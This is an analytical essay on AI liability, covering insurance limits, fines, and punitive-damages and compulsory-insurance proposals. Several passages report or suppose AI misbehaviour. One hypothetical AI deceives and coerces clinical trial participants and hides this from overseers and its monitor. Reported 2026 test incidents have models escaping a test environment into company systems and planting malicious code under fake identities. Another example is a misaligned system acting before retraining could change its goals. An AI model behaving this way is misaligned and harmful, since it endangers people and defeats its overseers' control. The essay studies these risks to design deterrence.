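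The threat of losing future profits is an unreliable substitute for damages. Shareholders' losses depend on how customers, investors and governments react, and may bear little relation to the harm. A developer falling behind its rivals also has fewer future profits to protect, and might decide that a risky release is its best chance of catching up.

### How much insurance developers have

Insurance could let a developer pay for more harm, but the known policies are small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Dey (2025), summarising that report for Reuters, says one source thought the true figure was significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face.

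OpenAI had also considered insuring itself, perhaps through a "captive", an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can help a company set money aside, but CSIS points out that it only divides up the company's own balance sheet. It increases what victims could collect only if it buys cover from outside insurers.

Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had given indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, with no upper limit. After a disaster, these could add to the claims on the company.

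Ordinary business insurance policies may cover many small AI accidents, but they exclude much of what people fear most. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for any one error, however many people sue over it. If an AI system disabled a power grid, the developer might have no policy that covered the damage.

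### Why insurers are excluding AI

Most business insurance policies now in force do not mention AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Insurers have responded by writing exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, which took effect in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion that would bar any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI.

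More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, CSIS reports, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval does not always change cover; AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but had no plans to use it. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting another exclusion, for AI agents, which act with little human supervision.

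These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. They still matter to victims, because a hospital or bank that relied on a faulty model may be easier to sue than the company that built it, and without insurance it may have less to pay with. Developers also use contracts to leave losses with their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. An injured bystander who never signed the contract isn't bound by that limit and could still sue OpenAI for the full harm.

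Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI, because thousands of businesses may use the same model and a single fault could harm all of them at once. A car insurer can predict its costs because one customer's crash rarely makes another customer crash. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from and cannot easily see how a customer uses AI. Specialist insurers sell cover designed for AI, but CSIS found that they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

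More experience might help insurers set prices, but it would not remove the limit on their capital. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to regulators' figures that Trout cites. A surplus is what insurers have left after setting aside money for the claims they expect. The running example's $1 trillion harm would use up nearly all of it, and the same money also has to back policies for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Trout estimates that the limits on all American policies add up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion, which insurers can promise only because they never expect to pay it all at once.

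When it went public, Anthropic warned investors in its original prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The industry might also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic added that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

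Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is stronger evidence about insurance, because it matches what brokers and insurers have said and done.

### The largest fines

Governments can also fine developers, but the maximum fines in the United States are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for failings such as not publishing a safety framework or not reporting a serious incident. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty also applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it doesn't cover many of the companies least able to pay damages.

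New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million but reduced them in a deal with the governor.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines because it ties them to a company's worldwide turnover. The highest is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is greater, for practices that the Act bans. The rules most relevant to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are those on general-purpose AI models, and the maximum fine for breaching them is €15 million or 3% of turnover, again whichever is greater. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a whole year, 3% would be about $2 billion and 7% about $4.7 billion.

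The table compares the 3% fine with two ways of paying for harm. It assumes that no other creditor has a claim on the developer's money.

| Size of harm | A $2 billion fine, as a share of the harm | Share that $20 billion of insurance would cover | Share that $200 billion in cash would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (the SB 53 threshold) | 200% | All | All |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 1.6% | 16% | All |
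| $1 trillion (the running example) | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the US) | 0.0125% | 0.125% | 1.25% |

Unlike a court awarding damages, a regulator can fine a developer for breaking a rule before anyone gets hurt. The regulator may also be much more likely to catch a missing safety report than a court is to collect $1 trillion, so a small fine may be enough to make a company file the report. But such a fine adds almost nothing to what the company would lose in a catastrophe, and the money goes to the government instead of the victims.

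### Is inability to pay the main problem?

Weil treats inability to pay as a central obstacle to controlling AI risk through liability. So does Benjamin Gil Friedman, who proposed in 2025 that AI companies should share responsibility for damages that one of them cannot pay. Trout used to agree, but because of his $20 billion test, he now thinks other distortions matter at least as much for the richest developers.

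The race for market share encourages some kinds of safety work more than others. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so the company that fixes the problem will win business. Work that makes a rare catastrophe less likely does much less to attract customers, it costs money up front, and rivals can copy the results. Trout adds that a disaster at one developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power in 1979. Each company bears only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. He also expects founders of young companies to be overconfident.

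Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, as evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. This is reasonable evidence that developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show why, since a company that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe would also spend too little.

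Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He may well be right. But $80 billion is 8% of a $1 trillion harm, so we can infer little from this about how they would act if their companies had to pay for all of it.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different sizes of harm in mind. Google and Anthropic could each pay for a $20 billion accident, so inability to pay barely affects how careful they are about harms of that size, and the other distortions Trout describes matter more. Weil is more concerned with harms that no company or insurer could pay for. Even the richest developers would fall far short of paying for $1 trillion or more in harm, so they have too little incentive to be careful unless the fear of losing future profits makes up for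 it.

For those larger harms, the distortions can also multiply. In the running example, the $100 billion developer already leaves ten times the efficient risk. If it also underestimates the probability of an accident tenfold, it will stop taking precautions when the true probability is 1%, 100 times the efficient level. Making it able to pay in full or correcting its beliefs would each reduce the risk tenfold, but either change alone would still leave ten times the efficient risk.

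Trout still expects insurance to help with smaller developers that could not pay for the harm they cause. For the largest developers, he supports compulsory catastrophe insurance mainly because an insurer has no stake in the race between them and could insist on precautions that a developer in a hurry would skip.

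## Punitive damages for near misses

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe can usually afford to lose lawsuits over smaller accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes using those lawsuits to charge developers for the larger risk. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, the developer would pay punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation.

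Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

Under ordinary tort law, the participants would recover only $10 million between them. Weil would have the jury also estimate the risk of catastrophe that the developer created by deploying the system. The developer could not have known in advance that a system capable of lying and hiding its lies would cause harm in only one clinical trial. If the jury put the risk at 0.2% and the average harm at $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Each of the 100 participants would receive an equal share of that sum, $20 million, in punitive damages, as well as $100,000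 in compensation.

This calculation would include only uninsurable risks, because ordinary damages already cover harms that a developer or its insurer can pay for. Weil told AXRP that courts should start with a low threshold for uninsurable harm and let developers raise it with evidence. A developer that had bought a $100 billion policy, for example, would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion.

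### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, which was $2 billion in the clinical trial. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the conduct could be expected to cause. The plaintiff's share of the award is CP divided by CT. Each participant suffered $100,000 of a $10 million total, so each receives 1% of $2 billion.

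Weil is inconsistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but then suggests that juries can add up the harm the system actually did, as his clinical trial example does. The difference matters whenever the smaller accident was not certain to happen, because the award has to grow as near misses become rarer. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that the system would injure the participants, and it threatened no other compensable harm. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, and the formula gives each participant $200 million, or $20 billion in all. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion costs the developer $2 billion on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. If the jury instead uses the $10 million of harm actually done, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying $2 billion. That costs it $200 million on average, only a tenth of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

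EP and EA measure how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. EP is an elasticity, the percentage fall in the uninsurable risk for each 1% fall in the plaintiff's expected harm. If precautions halve the plaintiff's expected harm, EP is 1 when they also halve the uninsurable risk and 0.2 when they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms the system might cause.

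Suppose a system can be expected to cause $1 million of harm by deceiving people and another $1 million by making arithmetic mistakes. Training it not to deceive people probably makes a catastrophe less likely, while fixing its arithmetic does little. If the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for arithmetic mistakes, the average is 0.6. With N at $2 billion, victims of deception would receive about $1,667 in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, and victims of bad arithmetic about $333. The developer still expects to pay $2 billion in punitive damages, but five-sixths of that is now for harm caused by deception.

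The elasticities matter mainly because juries will estimate N only roughly. A developer that expects this may concentrate on avoiding lawsuits, so the elasticities direct most of the punitive damages to the lawsuits that it can best avoid by making a catastrophe less likely. If juries could measure N perfectly, any precaution that made a catastrophe less likely would reduce N, and the developer would owe less even if the precaution didn't prevent smaller accidents.

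### How rare near misses can be

In the running example, the developer has $100 billion in assets and still has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit is 1%, the award must be $100 billion to make the developer's expected payment $1 billion. That is everything the developer owns, before it compensates the victims of the near miss or repays its lenders. If the chance is 0.5%, the award must be $200 billion, and the developer could pay at most half.

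More generally, if q is the chance of a successful near-miss lawsuit and y is the developer's assets, the award has to be N/q. The developer can pay that much only if

q ≥ N / y

If the probability of a near miss is lower than the expected harm divided by the developer's assets, no award can make the developer pay for the whole risk. The table gives this threshold for a developer with $100 billion in assets, again valuing each life at $10 million.

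| Risk | Expected harm | Lowest workable chance of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% chance of $1 trillion of harm | $100 million | 0.1% |
| 0.1% chance of $1 trillion of harm | $1 billion | 1% |
| 0.1% chance of $16 trillion of harm | $16 billion | 16% |
| One-in-a-million chance of human extinction | $80 billion | 80% |
| One-in-100,000 chance of human extinction | $800 billion | None |

Weil often uses a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as an example. Even for a risk that small, the developer could pay the award only if a near miss were more likely than not. If the risk were one in 100,000, the developer could not pay even if a near miss were certain.

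The threat can still change behaviour somewhat below the limit, because a safer developer would owe a smaller award. In the earlier model of precaution, spending another $230 million on care would cut the developer's risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, that spending is easily worthwhile, because it reduces expected punitive damages from $1 billion to $100 million. If the chance is 0.24%, the developer just breaks even. Without the extra care, it expects to lose $240 million to an award that takes all its assets. The extra care lowers that to $100 million and also saves $90 million in expected losses from the catastrophe itself, for a total saving of $230 million. Below about 0.24%, the extra care costs more than it saves, so the developer would rather risk the larger award. These figures assume that juries estimate the risk of catastrophe correctly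 and that extra care doesn't change the chance of a near miss.

### Would a near miss come first?

The main factual dispute about the proposal is whether near misses are common enough. The economist Robin Hanson expects them to be. *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023) lists the many things that would have to go wrong before a self-improving AI system killed everyone. He reasons that for every case in which all of them happened, there should be many in which only some did. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or seize control of its computers but be unable to do much more.

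Weil is less sure, but he told AXRP that the mechanism doesn't need any near misses to work. If developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller accident first, they will take precautions to avoid punitive damages, and ideally no jury will ever have to award them.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that a misaligned system, one with goals its developer did not intend, might care only about a narrow task and not mind who found out afterwards. He also cited work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that expect further training to change their goals. Such a system might act before it was likely to succeed, because its goals might be changed if it waited.

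These are reasons to expect some near misses, but they don't establish how many. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. A developer confident that its system would cause either no harm or a catastrophe could ignore the punitive damages.

Events in 2026 support the view that AI systems often misbehave visibly before they can do catastrophic damage. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

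But deterrence depends on the chance of a successful lawsuit, which is lower. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the organisations had not noticed the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Hugging Face knew about its intrusion, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for now, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Much larger awards would persuade more victims to sue, but they would also give developers a strong reason not to tell victims what had happened.

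### Preventing only the small harms

A developer could try to avoid punitive damages by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train a model to stop telling the kinds of lies that customers notice, but leave it willing to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil told AXRP that this worries him.

His formula offers some protection. If a developer halves the expected compensable harm but leaves the uninsurable risk unchanged, CT halves and N stays the same, so each remaining victim receives twice as much in punitive damages. The developer saves on compensation but not on punitive damages. The protection works only if juries use expected harm for CT. If they use the harm that actually occurred, the total punitive award stays at N, and a developer that makes near misses half as likely also halves its expected punitive damages.

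Even with the right version of CT, the protection ends once the award exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose the $100 billion developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. The award should rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the developer can still lose only $100 billion. Its expected payment therefore falls from $1 billion to $100 million, and would fall to zero if it prevented every near miss, although the public is no safer from catastrophe.

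A developer could find it cheaper to suppress evidence of danger than to prevent accidents. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that liability discourages companies from testing for dangers and disclosing them, because their records can show that they knew about a risk. Such knowledge can already expose a company to punitive damages. Under Weil's proposal, it could add billions of dollars to an award, since the developer's own tests would often be the best evidence of the uninsurable risk.

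Weil would hold a developer responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew, so a company could not avoid responsibility by refusing to test. But a jury would have to work out what the missing tests would have found, which makes the case much harder for a plaintiff than one with a damning internal report.

### What juries would have to estimate

Weil suggests that model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, could help juries estimate N. Evaluators would list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances were 5% and 2%, and the harm would be $1 trillion, that item would add $1 billion to N. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators would probably have missed some ways.

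The jury would have to assess the risk as it stood when the developer trained or deployed the system. By the time of the trial, the developer would probably have withdrawn it, so little risk would remain, but the injury would make the system look more dangerous than it had before. Weil would let evaluators use the injury to choose which dangers to study but not to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers had been. The failure could still help a jury decide what the developer ought to have known.

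In almost every American state, a dead person's family can claim for what they lost, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since there would be no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would accept that result, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

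Weil answers the objection that juries cannot estimate tiny probabilities by arguing that they don't have to be accurate in every case. Juries already put a price on pain and suffering after hearing experts for both sides. As long as their estimates are not too high or too low on average, developers will expect to pay about the right amount. He adds that any policy to reduce AI risk requires some estimate of that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed.

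Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is unconvinced by punitive damages for near misses. He expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and vary widely, and he thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He also doubts that courts could easily find small harms related to uninsurable ones. He would instead have the government charge developers a fee in advance.

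Weil's point about averages holds for a developer that can pay any award, but not for one with limited assets. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion in assets would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, an average of $60 billion. Appeals would also lower the average, because American courts reduce unconstitutionally high punitive awards but have no matching constitutional duty to raise low ones.

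Experts on AI risk also disagree by much more than a factor of two. One credible witness might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 0.001%. The second estimate would make the award a hundred times smaller.

### Constitutional limits

To win punitive damages in a US court, a plaintiff would usually have to show that the developer acted with malice or recklessness. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove this about an AI developer, so he wants courts or legislatures to drop the requirement. Ramakrishnan thinks developers are more exposed than that. He writes that a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it released a dangerous model and defended itself by saying that it could not reduce the risk.

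Weil drops the requirement for an economic reason. If only one in ten victims of a wrong sues, the wrongdoer pays too little unless each successful plaintiff receives ten times the harm, whether or not anyone acted maliciously. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made this argument decades ago, and courts have not adopted it. Weil admits that this bodes badly for his own proposal, which goes further by making developers pay for harm that never happened, rather than for harm done to people who never sued.

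The Supreme Court has also held that very large punitive awards can violate the constitutional right to due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. The Alabama courts awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court struck down the punitive award as grossly excessive. It reasoned that companies are entitled to fair notice of how severely a state might punish them, and it told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct.

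In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation went much beyond single digits. Weil's clinical trial award has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion he wants the developer to pay. For the $100 billion developer to owe $100 billion in punitive damages at that ratio, the near miss itself would have to cause about $11 billion of harm.

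The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, and the main opinion took into account how much the company's scheme could have cost the victim if it had succeeded. That reasoning could support punitive damages for near misses, but *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes it much harder to extend. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and added that the only potential harm a court may consider is harm to the plaintiff.

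Almost all of Weil's award is for potential harm to other people. He would award each clinical trial participant $20 million, but if $2 billion of expected harm were spread evenly over the US population, each participant's share would be about $6. Sending part of the money to an AI safety fund, as he suggests, may not solve the problem, because Oregon law already directed 60% of punitive awards to a fund for crime victims when the Court decided *Williams*.

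The widow's award eventually survived because Oregon's supreme court upheld it again on state-law grounds. Its ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was nearly 100 to 1, so a single-digit ratio is not an absolute limit. But the jury was punishing a company for a long campaign of deceit about a product that killed her husband. A developer that took reasonable care and got unlucky would be much less reprehensible.

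Weil's best hope is legislation. A state statute that announced the punitive damages in advance would give developers the notice that *Gore* requires, and it could also remove that state's malice requirement. It would not clearly satisfy *Williams*, which rested partly on a defendant's right to answer the claims of each person it is said to have harmed. Legislatures also may not want to pass such a statute. Weil acknowledges that when they change tort law, they nearly always make it harder to sue.

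### Hanson's "foom liability"

Hanson proposed a similar scheme before Weil did. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson would make owners strictly liable for certain harms by AI systems, require them to insure, and set the total damages by formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose the numbers M (above zero) and F (above one). N, which is unrelated to Weil's N, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven are that the AI system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had undergone a large change in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole property from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

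Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 5. In the clinical trial, the AI system acted as an agent and deceived people, and a jury might also find that its owners monitored it negligently. If all three conditions were met and the harm was $10 million, the damages would be $20 million multiplied by 125, or $2.5 billion. This is close to Weil's $2 billion only because of the values chosen for M and F.

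The jury would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Hanson, who worries less than many people about AI catastrophes, wanted a policy that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see the scheme helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and juries would still have plenty of discretion because several of the conditions are matters of degree. In the clinical trial, the parties might well dispute whether the system could do a "wide" range of tasks, and meeting that fourth condition would raise the damages to $12.5 billion. The formula also doesn't adjust for how rare near misses are. Lawmakers would have to allow for that when they chose M and F, which would require the kind of risk estimate Hanson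 hoped to avoid.

Damages are easier to predict under Hanson's rule, which matters because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Weil's formula is better targeted, but its inputs are much harder to measure. Weil would welcome a simpler formula that approximated his own, and a legislature could require juries to use it, but so far nobody has produced one.

### A near miss that injured nobody

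In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

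An engineer would call this a near miss, but it would probably not support a claim for damages. Negligence and strict liability for dangerous activities both require an actual injury, and a court cannot add punitive damages without a successful claim. Weil's formula gives the same result, since if the plaintiff's compensatory damages, CP, are zero, then S is zero, however large the uninsurable risk was.

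A few legal rights can be enforced without proof of loss. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company deliberately trespassed on a couple's land by dragging a mobile home across their field after they had refused permission. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages on top of a symbolic $1. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass to a company's computers when they neither damaged the machines nor stopped them working. A rejected proposal to change code looks more like an unwanted email than a deliberate trespass on land.

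Even if a court compensated the maintainer for wasted time, the award would be small, because Weil's formula ties punitive damages to the harm the plaintiff suffered rather than to how close the disaster came. If the court valued the time at $500, and the expected compensable harm was $1 million and the expected uninsurable harm $1 billion, the maintainer would receive $500,000 in punitive damages. That amount would hardly affect a company with Anthropic's revenue.

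Hanson's formula does better here, at least in theory. Because M is above zero, the damages stay positive even when H is zero. With three conditions and the values used for the clinical trial, an incident that injured nobody would cost the owner $1.25 billion. But Hanson meant his rule for harms caused by AI, and he doesn't explain who could sue when nobody has been harmed.

The maintainer would also have to decide whom to sue. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses both facts, and Anthropic could use them to argue that AISI was responsible. Many governments are shielded from such claims. Even if AISI lost, damages would do little to deter it, and Weil accepts that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

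The break-in at Hugging Face would make a stronger case, because someone entered a company's systems without permission. Cohen and colleagues ask whether such incidents could expose developers to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A company can sue under that law if an intrusion costs it at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating. But if that cost is the only basis for the suit, the company can recover only its economic losses and would need another claim to obtain punitive damages. The law firm Mishcon de Reya questions whether the UK's 1990 hacking statute covers a developer that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of such harm.

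Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers strictly liable for events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, but they would still owe money only for the harm that resulted. A broader definition of a near miss would therefore not be enough to cover an incident like AISI's. A legislature would have to let a public authority collect money for the risk itself, without waiting for a victim to sue.

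## Compulsory liability insurance

An insured developer pays premiums whether or not an accident happens, so it pays for some of the risk it creates before anyone gets hurt. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, but a law can require it to, just as most American states require drivers to be insured.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance he expects to pay only $1,000, because he can lose no more than he owns. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. An accident would still take his remaining $95,000, which adds $950 and brings his expected cost to $5,950. He would never buy this policy voluntarily, because it costs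 $5,000 and he would lose everything in an accident anyway. But under the mandate he bears more than half of the expected harm instead of a tenth, so he has much more reason to consider whether the activity is worth doing.

### What the insurer can see

Whether he also takes more care depends on whether the insurer can observe his care. If it can, the insurer will charge him less when he becomes safer. Cutting the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.9% is worth $1,000 to society. Without insurance, the cut would save him $100. With $500,000 of cover, it would take $500 off his premium and save him about $95 more because he would be less likely to lose his remaining money.

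If the insurer cannot observe how careful someone is, being careful does not lower the premium, and insurance weakens the incentive to be careful. Shavell describes two ways this can happen. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 claim and has $80,000 of cover pays only $20,000 himself, so he has less reason to be careful, which is ordinary moral hazard. If the claim is $1 million and he has $500,000 of cover, he loses everything with or without the policy. But a $30,000 premium would leave him with only $170,000 to lose, and so slightly less reason to be careful.

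Even that small effect can change whether someone takes care. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with assets of 50 might cause a harm of 100, and spending 2.49 on care would cut the probability from 15% to 10%. Uninsured, he takes care, because it reduces his expected loss by 5% of 50, or 2.5. If the law requires his assets and cover to total 87, the premium leaves him with about 46 at most, so care would save him only about 2.3. He stops taking care, and the probability goes back up to 15%.

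Shavell concluded in a 1986 article that the law should require insurance for the whole harm when insurers can observe how careful the insured party is. In a 2005 article, he added that this could shut people out of an activity if they cannot afford the premium, even when the activity is worth more than the harm it risks. He is less worried about companies, because they can often borrow against expected profits. This reasoning applies better to a large AI developer than to one that gives its model away, because nobody will lend against benefits that go to the model's users.

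### Cover for the $100 billion developer

Suppose the developer in the running example had to buy $20 billion of cover, far more than insurers now sell for AI risks, and its insurer could observe its care. The developer would behave as if it had about $120 billion at stake, because a catastrophe would take its own $100 billion and reducing the risk would also lower its premium on the $20 billion of cover. With the same probability function as before, the remaining probability of a catastrophe would fall only from 0.1% to about 0.083%.

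The table shows the effect of larger and smaller policies at a fair price, ignoring the small amount by which the premium reduces the developer's assets.

| Required cover | Developer's stake | Remaining probability | Extra spending on care | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | 0.1% | None | None |
| $2 billion | $102 billion | 0.098% | $2 million | $2 million |
| $20 billion | $120 billion | 0.083% | $18 million | $17 million |
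| $100 billion | $200 billion | 0.05% | $69 million | $50 million |
| $900 billion | $1 trillion | 0.01% | $230 million | $90 million |

The developer could easily afford a fair premium for full cover, $90 million, but a single $900 billion policy would tie up most of the capital of the American property and casualty insurance industry.

The same $20 billion policy would affect a small developer much more. An uninsured developer with $1 billion in assets spends nothing on care and leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it had to buy $20 billion of cover priced according to its risk, it would cut that probability to about 0.5%. Its expected costs would rise from $100 million to about $400 million, so it might decide not to release the system.

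If the insurer could not observe care, a $20 billion policy would barely change the risk that the developer with $100 billion in assets causes a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because the developer would still lose everything and the premium would be tiny compared with its assets. But the policy would pay in full for any accident costing up to $20 billion, so the threat of damages would no longer give the developer a reason to prevent these smaller accidents unless the policy left it a share of the loss.

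### Car insurance and road deaths

Car insurers have traditionally known little about how their customers drive, so theory predicts that compulsory insurance will make some drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) tested this in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, using data on every American state and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states introduced mandates. The detailed figures here come from the working-paper version, Cohen and Dehejia (2003).

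Compulsory insurance reduced the share of drivers without insurance by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. To estimate how the newly insured drivers behaved, Cohen and Dehejia used the mandates as an instrumental variable, looking only at changes in insurance that the laws caused. Each percentage-point fall in uninsured drivers led to about 2% more road deaths, or 26 a year in an average state. Drivers apparently took less care once insured, even though bad driving also endangered their own lives.

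These estimates imply that a typical mandate raised road deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the mandates' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear result, and the estimate changed sign depending on the years and controls they included. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. The study is therefore better evidence that insurance made some drivers careless than that mandates made the roads deadlier overall.

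*On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of cover. But monitoring by insurers seems to make drivers safer. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer when tracked.

### Underground fuel tanks

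Petrol stations are easier to insure than AI developers, because an insurer can learn a great deal from the age and construction of the tanks. Since the late 1980s, American federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that typically charged about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer's prices later ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one.

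Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
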